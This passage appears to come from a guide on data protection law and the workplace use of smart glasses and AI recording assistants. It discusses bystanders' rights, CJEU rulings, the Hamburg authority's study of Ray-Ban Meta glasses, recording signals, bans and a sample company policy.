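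## Bystanders who have not consented

CNIL's compendium on smart glasses notes that people who don't know someone has collected their data do not try to see, correct or delete it. This problem most affects bystanders, the people a device captures although they neither operate it nor chose to use it. An engineer who sat in the pump meeting can ask the firm for a copy of the recording, but a passer-by whom a technician's glasses filmed in a corridor is unlikely to ask, because she does not know she was filmed.

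### Who is within range

In its voice-assistant guidelines, the EDPB distinguishes registered, unregistered and accidental users. An employer must also consider people who do not speak to the device and people who are not present.

| Person | Example at the firm | How the firm can inform them |
|---|---|---|
| Registered user | The department head, who has an account | Setup screen and staff privacy notice |
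| Unregistered user | A visitor who asks the room device to dim the lights | Notice next to the device |
| Accidental user | Someone who says a word that sounds like the hotword | Light and sound when the device activates |
| Person merely present | A customer standing behind the pump a technician films | Announcement before the recording |
| Person talked about | Jonas, whose hospital visit a colleague mentions | Staff privacy notice, or a message afterwards |

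Suppose a supplier's sales representative comes to a meeting about pumps that an AI assistant is recording. She is not an employee, but she wants the order and may be reluctant to object to her customer's recording. Her consent is therefore a weak legal basis, and the firm does better to rely on its legitimate interest in keeping minutes. It can mention the assistant in the invitation, put a sign on the door and have the chair announce the recording. If she objects, someone takes notes by hand instead.

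A colleague who walks behind a video caller is harder to inform. Suppose an engineer joins a customer's call from an open-plan office, and the customer's note-taker picks up the colleague's face and half of a telephone conversation. The customer's company is the controller for its recording, but it does not know the colleague is there. The engineer's employer can do more by providing headsets with a microphone close to the mouth, placing the desks used for calls against a wall and turning on background blurring on the laptops. When staff call from home, the person in the background may be a child, so the employer should let them switch the camera off.

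On the way to the boiler in a customer's home, the technician's glasses may capture medicine on a shelf, an open letter and other members of the household. The customer can consent freely if the appointment, the price and the quality of the repair are the same without the glasses, but cannot consent on behalf of anyone else in the home, such as a lodger. The technician should keep the glasses in their case until he reaches the boiler, ask before putting them on, and close the door if there is one.

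### The household exemption

The GDPR does not apply to a natural person's "purely personal or household activity" (Article 2(2)(c)). The CJEU has interpreted this exemption narrowly in three cases that the Hamburg data protection authority used in its 2026 study of smart glasses.

In 2003 the CJEU held that publishing personal data on the internet, where an indefinite number of people can read them, is not a household activity. The case concerned Bodil Lindqvist, a volunteer in a Swedish parish, who had put up web pages about herself and 18 colleagues and mentioned that one had injured her foot and was working part-time. The court applied the same reasoning in 2019 to Sergejs Buivids, who had filmed officers in a Latvian police station and posted the video on YouTube.

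František Ryneš fixed a camera under the roof of his family's home in the Czech Republic after repeated attacks on the house. The camera filmed the entrance, the public footpath and the door of the house opposite. He did not publish the footage, but it helped the police to identify two suspects. In 2014 the CJEU held that the household exemption does not cover a camera that films even part of a public space, because such a camera points outwards from the private sphere. The ruling did not make the camera unlawful, since Ryneš could still argue that protecting his family and property was a legitimate interest.

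A company cannot use the household exemption, because it is not a natural person and repairing pumps for money is not a household activity. The firm is processing data for its business wherever the technician films, even in a customer's living room, where everything in the picture is part of someone's private life.

### When employees wear their own glasses

A technician may also wear his own camera glasses to work. If the firm asks technicians to photograph faults with their own glasses, or knows that they do and uses the pictures, it is the controller, as it would be with company glasses. If a technician films a colleague for fun, he is the controller because he chose the purpose. The household exemption is unlikely to apply, since he is filming people outside his private life, and it will not apply once he posts the clip.

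The firm still has duties in the second case, because it must protect the customer data on its screens and in its workshop. In a letter about hospital staff who wear smart glasses on duty, *Anfrage zur datenschutzrechtlichen Zulässigkeit von Smart Glasses im Krankenhausdienst* (2026), Thuringia's data protection authority (TLfDI) writes that the glasses can store photos, videos and voice messages on the connected phone, but can also send them through the phone to Meta for processing. A picture of a customer's control room could then end up in a private account at a company that has no contract with the maintenance firm. The simplest rule is that nobody uses private glasses for work, and that anyone who wears them on the premises keeps the camera and microphones off.

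### The Stockholm body cameras

On 18 December 2025 the CJEU ruled on when people must be told that a wearable camera is filming them (case C-422/24). Stockholm's public transport company had given its ticket inspectors body cameras to protect them from threats and to document the identity of passengers who had to pay a penalty fare. The cameras filmed continuously and overwrote the footage after two minutes, later shortened to one, unless an inspector pressed a button to keep it.

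The Swedish data protection authority fined the company SEK 16 million in 2021, including SEK 4 million for failing to inform passengers properly under Article 13 GDPR. That article applies when a controller collects data from the person concerned. An appeal court cancelled this part of the fine because it thought Article 13 did not cover body cameras. The alternative, Article 14, applies when a controller obtains data from another source. It usually gives the controller up to a month to inform people, and removes the duty to inform them if that would take disproportionate effort.

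The CJEU held that Article 13 applies, because a controller collects data from a person by observing them, even if that person does not knowingly provide data or do anything at all. If Article 14 applied instead, passengers would learn nothing at the time of filming, and the company could in effect watch them in secret.

The choice of article matters to the maintenance firm because Article 13 has only one exception, for people who already have the information. The firm therefore cannot claim that it would take too much effort to inform everyone its glasses film. If it cannot tell people, it has to avoid filming them. Overwriting the images does not help much either. The Stockholm cameras were filming passengers before an inspector pressed the button, so the company could not wait until then to inform them. Glasses with a rolling buffer of images work in the same way.

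Jonas's colleagues mentioned him in his absence, so the firm obtained his data from them rather than from him, and Article 14 applies. The firm can cover most such remarks in its general notice to staff by explaining that recorded meetings may contain statements about colleagues and that it deletes the transcripts within three working days.

The CJEU accepts layered notice, in which a warning sign gives the most important information and the rest is available somewhere people can easily reach. A technician could wear a badge with a camera symbol, the firm's name and the words "live help with repairs", and carry cards with a link to the full notice. The AEPD also wants people to be able to tell at any point that a recording is still running. A caretaker who enters the plant room ten minutes after the recording starts would miss an opening announcement, so the firm also needs a signal that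 lasts as long as the recording.

### Inside the Ray-Ban Meta glasses

The recording light is supposed to be that lasting signal on consumer glasses. Hamburg's data protection authority, which is responsible for Meta in Germany, published a study of the Ray-Ban Meta glasses on 10 September 2026. According to PPC Land (2026), the study combined a teardown of the first-generation Wayfarer model from 2023 with tests of its app and a legal analysis. It also compared the model's recording light with that of the second generation.

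The first-generation frame holds a 12-megapixel wide-angle camera, five microphones, two speakers and 32 gigabytes of memory. The investigators could not read the memory chip because it had no accessible contacts and did not fit standard adapters. They learned more from the app, which they ran on an Android phone while monitoring its traffic. Most of the traffic was encrypted, but the one connection they could decrypt sent Meta the phone's model, its software version and a lasting device identifier every time the app synchronised. A log on the phone listed each voice command with its time and the text of the assistant's answer.

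In the hotword test, "Hey Meta" and "OK Meta" activated the glasses almost only when the wearer said them, which the investigators attributed to the position of the microphones. Similar words such as "metamorphosis" rarely activated the glasses by mistake, and when they did, the glasses usually detected the error and stopped recording. A bystander is therefore unlikely to activate the glasses by accident, and the greater risk is that the wearer activates them without the bystander noticing.

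The light behaves differently depending on the model and the function:

| Function | First generation | Second generation |
|---|---|---|
| Photo | Bright flash of about a second | Not described separately |
| Video | Alternates between dim and bright | Alternates between off and bright, which is easier to see |
| Question to the AI about the surroundings | Dim | Off |

The last row matters most to the maintenance firm, because the newer light stays off when a technician asks a question such as "which valve is this?"

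In both generations, the investigators found the light practically invisible outdoors and in direct sunlight. Only people close to the wearer and looking almost straight at the glasses could reliably see it. Nicolaus (2026), in *Datenschutzbehörde sieht bei Meta Smart Glasses Risiko für heimliche Aufnahmen*, criticises the study for not making clear from which distances and angles the authority tested the light. A buyer could easily fill this gap by photographing the devices it is considering from one, three and five metres, from the front, at 45 degrees and from the side, both in the workshop and outdoors, for a total of 18 combinations. It could then ask people who do not know about the test what they noticed.

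A wearer can also hide the light. The camera is supposed to switch off when a sensor detects that the light is covered, but some stickers and paints hide the light from view while letting enough daylight through to the sensor. The glasses also checked the sensor only when a video started, so someone who covered the light a second later could go on filming.

#### Face recognition

The app's database contained empty tables with names such as "face_group" and "face_to_face_group". The investigators found no evidence that the glasses were identifying anyone. The software did detect faces so it could cover them with a circle in some stored images.

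The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights organisation, and the magazine Wired found more. They reported in June 2026 that the glasses contained face-recognition software, which a user could manually trigger to recognise people the glasses had captured before. Meta changed the software at the end of that month. PPC Land suggests that the two investigations probably looked at different versions, in which case both findings can be right. A firm that tests the glasses before buying them therefore learns little about later updates, so its contract terms on new functions have to cover face recognition too.

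#### Deletion menus

When the investigators tested the app in autumn 2025, users could not delete all their conversations with the assistant at once. Meta added a button for this in spring 2026, but it does not clear the "Voice Activity Log", a second list of the same requests in another menu. Withdrawing permission to store voice recordings stops new ones from being saved but does not delete existing ones. The permission setting is several levels down under "Device Settings", while the "Data & Privacy" menu offers only an export.

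Only the wearer has access to these menus, so if a customer asks the firm to delete a picture of her kitchen, the technician has to find it in each of these places. The firm should test this during its trial with a picture of an employee who has volunteered.

#### Responsibility for AI training

In the authority's view, a wearer who uses the glasses to record identifiable people is the controller for that recording, unless the household exemption applies. When a technician wears company glasses, the controller would be the firm, because the technician follows its instructions.

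The wearer's responsibility grows if Meta uses the material to train its AI, which it has done since May 2025 unless the wearer objects. The authority considers that a private wearer then loses the household exemption altogether, because the data leave the wearer's private sphere for a company's own purpose. The wearer and Meta become joint controllers under Article 26 GDPR, and each needs a legal basis for processing the bystander's data.

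The authority found that neither of the two realistic legal bases, consent and legitimate interests, covers training on bystanders' data. Bystanders cannot consent to training they know nothing about. Legitimate interests fail the balancing test because bystanders have no relationship with Meta, they cannot object in time, and their data may be impossible to remove from a finished model. Meta does let bystanders object, but the process is more cumbersome than the wearer's and does not apply retroactively.

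Meta can cite a May 2025 judgment by the Higher Regional Court of Cologne, which allowed it to train AI on adults' public Facebook and Instagram posts on the basis of legitimate interests. The Hamburg authority replied that those users had accounts, had received information, could opt out and had made the posts public themselves. None of this is true of someone on a train whom a stranger films with the glasses. The authority has the better argument, but no court has yet considered it in a case about the glasses.

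#### Meta's defence

Meta has responded to criticism of the glasses mainly by addressing the light. Nicolaus notes that Meta forbids users to tamper with the light and has designed the glasses not to take pictures while it is covered. In July 2026, Meta announced that covering the light would also stop a recording (何, 2026, *歐盟發布智慧眼鏡隱私指引 防堵錄影功能侵害民眾權益*). If this works as announced, people can no longer start a video and keep filming with the light covered.

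何 reports that sellers on Amazon's Indian site still offer stickers to block the recording light on wearable cameras, including one advertised for secret recording in business meetings. Even a wearer who does not cover the light may be filming people who cannot see it in the sun.

### Why neither legal basis fits a stranger

To rely on consent, the firm would have to ask everyone in the picture before the camera starts. A technician who crosses a station concourse with the glasses on cannot ask three hundred people. CNIL's compendium describes obtaining consent from bystanders in the background as "practically impossible" in some situations.

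Relying on legitimate interests does not require asking bystanders for consent, but the balancing test considers what people can reasonably expect. Someone who has not noticed a camera does not expect one. Less visible recording therefore counts more in the bystander's favour, which weakens this legal basis in the cases where it was meant to help, when nobody can ask. The Hamburg authority concluded that the balance will favour the bystander in most everyday situations unless the wearer of Meta's AI glasses takes extra steps. Recording people outside one's close family and friends will "generally" not be allowed, according to MLex's *Meta AI Glasses use will usually breach EU privacy rules* (2026).

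Smart glasses give bystanders neither of the warnings they get when tourists photograph crowds or shops film customers without asking. A raised phone is a clear sign that someone may be taking a picture, and a shop camera stays in one place, where a sign at the door can announce it. In its *Statement on Smart glasses* (2026), the EDPB adds that even people who recognise the glasses may change how they behave, because they cannot tell whether they are on camera.

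An employer can avoid much of the dilemma because it decides where its staff use the glasses. Suppose ten technicians wear them all day on 220 days a year and each passes 50 strangers a day. The glasses then have up to

10 × 220 × 50 = 110,000

encounters with people who know nothing about them. If technicians put them on only at the machine, for three jobs a day with two other people nearby, the number falls to

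10 × 220 × 3 × 2 = 13,200.

These figures are assumptions, but the two groups differ in more than size. The technician can speak to each of the two people at the machine, who can then object or move out of the camera's view. With that notice and a specific repair to carry out, the firm has a reasonable case for relying on legitimate interests as its legal basis.

### Lights, sounds and announcements

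Few experiments have measured whether people notice a recording light. In *Somebody's Watching Me?* (2015), Rebecca Portnoff and colleagues tested the small light next to a laptop's camera. They found that 45 per cent of participants noticed it while working on the computer, and 5 per cent noticed it while doing a paper task in front of the computer. More participants noticed a symbol on the screen, with 93 per cent seeing it during computer tasks and 59 per cent during paper tasks.

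People may notice a light on glasses more often than one on a laptop, because they may look at a face more than at a screen frame. But the participants sat directly in front of the light, which most bystanders do not. If each of four people in a plant room independently had a 45 per cent chance of noticing the light, all four would notice it in only about 4 per cent of cases.

Wearers also doubt that the lights work. For *In Focus, Out of Privacy* (2024), Divyanshu Bhardwaj and colleagues asked 15 people to keep diaries about wearing camera glasses. The participants considered the indicators ineffective and felt burdened by having to protect other people's privacy themselves. The sample is small, but the findings suggest that an employer should not leave each technician to work out what to tell customers. Regulators have the same doubts. Rijo (2026) reports in *EDPB says smart glasses makers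 can't rely on wearers* that many bystanders never notice the lights, and CNIL notes in its compendium that comprehensive field tests are lacking.

In October 2026, the EDPB asked manufacturers for stronger recording signals. According to 何, it wants a light that is hard to disable, additional sounds such as a shutter click or an audible voice command, and Bluetooth alerts to nearby phones when a recording begins. B.T.'s *EU-råd vil gøre smartbrillers optagelser mere tydelige* (2026) reports that it also wants industry-wide standards and public information campaigns. The statement is not legally binding. Its most important point for a buyer may be that a company that receives the data cannot expect wearers to fulfil the company's own GDPR duties.

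No signal reaches everyone. People can't hear a click in a noisy workshop, and a deaf customer can't hear it anywhere. A phone alert reaches only people carrying a compatible phone with Bluetooth switched on, and on a busy square they might get so many alerts that they stop reading them. An announcement is the best first layer because the worker can explain who is watching and why, and invite an answer: "I'd like to show this valve to a colleague through my glasses. Is that all right?" This takes five seconds, and the firm can add a badge and a steady light for people who arrive later.

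### Shutters and no-recording zones

A light is also a poor signal because bystanders who do not see it lit cannot tell whether the camera is off or the light is covered, broken or too dim. A brightly coloured physical shutter over the lens, by contrast, shows them that the camera cannot film. If the shutter breaks or falls off, they see a bare lens and assume they are being filmed, which is safer than wrongly assuming they are not.

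CNIL's compendium cites Canadian advice to prefer devices with slide covers and physical mute buttons. The glasses need both, since covering the camera does not stop the microphones from picking up sound. The mute switch should cut power to the microphones, because a button that only sends a signal to the software works only if the software responds correctly. Few fashionable glasses have a shutter, but an employer buying ten pairs for repairs does not need them to be fashionable.

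The firm can mark no-recording zones with signs or enforce them with software. According to the compendium, exam rooms and courts have already restricted smart glasses, and the firm would do the same in changing rooms, toilets and the works council's office. At those doors, it could fix small radio transmitters that signal the glasses to switch off. But if a transmitter's battery runs out or the glasses miss the signal, the camera stays on.

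The reverse design is safer. The camera works only while the glasses receive a signal from a tag that the technician places next to the machine. A flat battery in the tag then delays the technician by a few minutes instead of exposing somebody in a changing room. The radio signal may pass through a wall, so the technician still has to be careful where he looks.

### Opt-out signals and detector apps

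*I-Pic* (2016), by Paarijaat Aditya and colleagues, describes a system meant to let bystanders refuse to appear in pictures. Their phones broadcast their owners' wishes by Bluetooth. The camera's software compares the faces in a picture with encrypted descriptions of the people nearby who do not want to appear, and blurs those it matches.

The design compares faces because a radio signal alone does not show which of five faces belongs to the person who objects. At work in the EU, this would raise the same difficulty as voice recognition in a room with visitors, because some of the people would never have enrolled. People without a phone, such as children, would have no protection. An opt-out also puts the effort on the person being recorded, although the GDPR requires the controller to justify the recording. A simple broadcast that means "somebody here objects" could make all company glasses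 nearby close their cameras without comparing faces. One person could then block everybody's repairs, which may be acceptable in a workshop of 200 people but hardly in a city.

Detector apps such as Nearby Glasses work without the manufacturer's cooperation. They scan for the Bluetooth messages that smart glasses send out, which often include a number identifying the manufacturer. If the number belongs to a maker of smart glasses, the app warns its user. It can show that glasses are probably nearby, but not who is wearing them or whether they are recording. A virtual-reality headset in the next flat could cause a false alarm, because other products by the same company may use the same number. The apps cannot detect glasses that send no Bluetooth messages.

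Such an app can help a security guard at the entrance to a laboratory, or someone who fears a particular person. An employer should not recommend it to visitors instead of informing them, because visitors would then have to install software to find out what the employer is obliged to tell them.

### Glasses as an aid for blind people

A blind person can use the same camera to read a letter, get a description of a room or detect an obstacle. The EDPB lists disability aid among the common uses of smart glasses. According to PPC Land, Meta donated 15,000 pairs to visually impaired adults in Ireland in July 2026. The donation is good publicity for Meta, but it also gives the users something they need.

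The Hamburg authority accepts that a blind user's interest in orientation and in participating in social life can, in individual cases, outweigh a bystander's interest. It argues that bystanders can often recognise such users by a cane, a guide dog or an armband. This argument is only partly convincing, because bystanders who see a cane can tell that someone is blind, but not that the glasses are filming, and not every blind person carries a cane or wants to display a disability. The importance of the blind user's need is a stronger reason to allow the glasses. The public may agree. In *The AT Effect* (2016), Halley Profita and colleagues surveyed 1,200 people about someone using a head-worn computer in public, and participants found it more acceptable when they learned that the device helped a person with a disability.

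Suppose the maintenance firm employs a blind accountant who uses smart glasses to read post and find a free chair in the canteen. The duty to accommodate disabled staff, which can justify live captions, could also make a blanket ban on smart glasses unlawful. The firm can instead protect her colleagues by providing glasses that take a picture only when she asks a question, delete it after answering and send nothing for training. She cannot see who is in the picture, so it would be unfair to expect her to warn everyone, and the device should do so with a click or a spoken notice. If she agrees, the firm can also tell colleagues once what the glasses do, so that she doesn't have to explain them at every table.

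The same reasoning does not cover a sighted technician, who can read a serial number with his own eyes and put the glasses away afterwards.

### A sales ban or a better design

The German organisation HateAid, which supports people facing digital violence, wants the authorities to stop the sale of the second-generation Wayfarer. It filed a criminal complaint with the cybercrime unit of the Frankfurt public prosecutor's office on 12 August 2026. The complaint is against the managements of Ray-Ban, Oakley and a Meta company in Ireland, and of the retailers Fielmann, Apollo-Optik, Mister Spex and MediaMarkt (HateAid, 2026).

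The complaint relies on section 8 of Germany's Telecommunications Digital Services Data Protection Act (TDDDG), which bans devices that look like everyday objects and are intended for filming or listening to people unnoticed. According to Notebookcheck, anyone who sells them faces a fine or up to two years in prison, and the state can confiscate the profits. HateAid argues that people can hardly tell the glasses from the ordinary sunglasses Ray-Ban modelled them on. The complaint is an allegation, and prosecutors still have to decide what to do with it.

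The Federal Network Agency, which enforces the ban, sees no grounds for applying it at present because it believes the light makes recording recognisable (Nicolaus, 2026, *Debatte um Smart Glasses*). The Hamburg authority's tests contradict this. In 2017, the agency used the same provision to ban Cayla, a talking doll with a hidden microphone (Reuter, 2026, *Datenschutzbehörde warnt vor erheblichen Risiken*).

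The tests undermine the agency's main reason but do not settle the case, because the law also requires that the device be *intended* for unnoticed recording. Meta can reply that it sells the glasses for holiday videos and built in a light. HateAid's best answer is that Meta chose to keep the light off when the wearer asks the AI about the surroundings. The outcome also matters to German employers, because Section 8 prohibits possession too. If the agency classified a model as a disguised camera, a firm could not keep the pairs it had already bought.

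Others are restricting the glasses in particular places. Hamburg's parliament passed a motion to ban them on public transport and in swimming pools and saunas, according to Euractiv's *Hambourg s'apprête à interdire les lunettes connectées dans les transports en commun*. Oslo has banned camera glasses in schools, and Norway's government wants a temporary ban in certain public places. iBusiness (2026) reports that the Dutch optician Hans Anders has stopped selling the Ray-Ban Meta glasses, and that Germany's federation of consumer organisations has sued the company that sells them and opened proceedings against Meta. But in California, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill in September that would have punished people for recording with smart glasses in places such as changing rooms and clinics. He considered its definition of a wearable recording device too broad.

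A ban does not depend on bystanders noticing anything or on wearers behaving well. It also works where Article 25 GDPR may not apply to the manufacturer. But a general ban would take a useful aid from blind people and a useful tool from technicians. Even a ban limited to buses would, without an exception, take that aid from blind passengers when they need to find the right stop. A ban also would not stop people from filming secretly with other devices, such as a camera hidden in a pen.

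HateAid's *Big Brother is watching* (2026) calls for both a sales ban on one model and binding rules on "Safety by Design". A rule that bans disguised cameras would still allow glasses with a visible lens, a shutter and a light that comes on for every function. Voluntary standards are unlikely to produce such glasses while manufacturers compete to make the camera less conspicuous. A binding design rule, with a sales ban for products that fail it, seems the best option.

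### Rules for the firm's glasses

Until such a rule exists, the firm has to choose its equipment and its conduct itself. Its policy could read:

- Technicians decide for themselves whether to use the glasses. Anyone who prefers a tablet suffers no disadvantage.
- The glasses stay in their case until the technician reaches the machine and go back into it when the job is done.
- Before switching them on, the technician tells everyone present who will see the picture and why. If anyone objects, the technician uses another method or waits until that person has left.
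- The camera shows a visible signal during every use, including questions to the assistant.
- In a home, the technician films only the appliance, and never children.
- Nobody takes camera glasses into changing rooms, toilets or medical rooms, even if they are off.
- Private glasses stay off at work, unless the firm has approved them as an aid for a disability.

The first rule follows the advice of the Berlin Group, an international group of data protection authorities cited in CNIL's compendium. The group advises that using such devices at work should be voluntary and that people who refuse should not be disadvantaged.

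The rule on private glasses will cause trouble for staff whose camera glasses have prescription lenses, because they need them to see and cannot take them off at the changing-room door. The firm can ask these employees to bring an ordinary prescription pair, and could reasonably pay for it.
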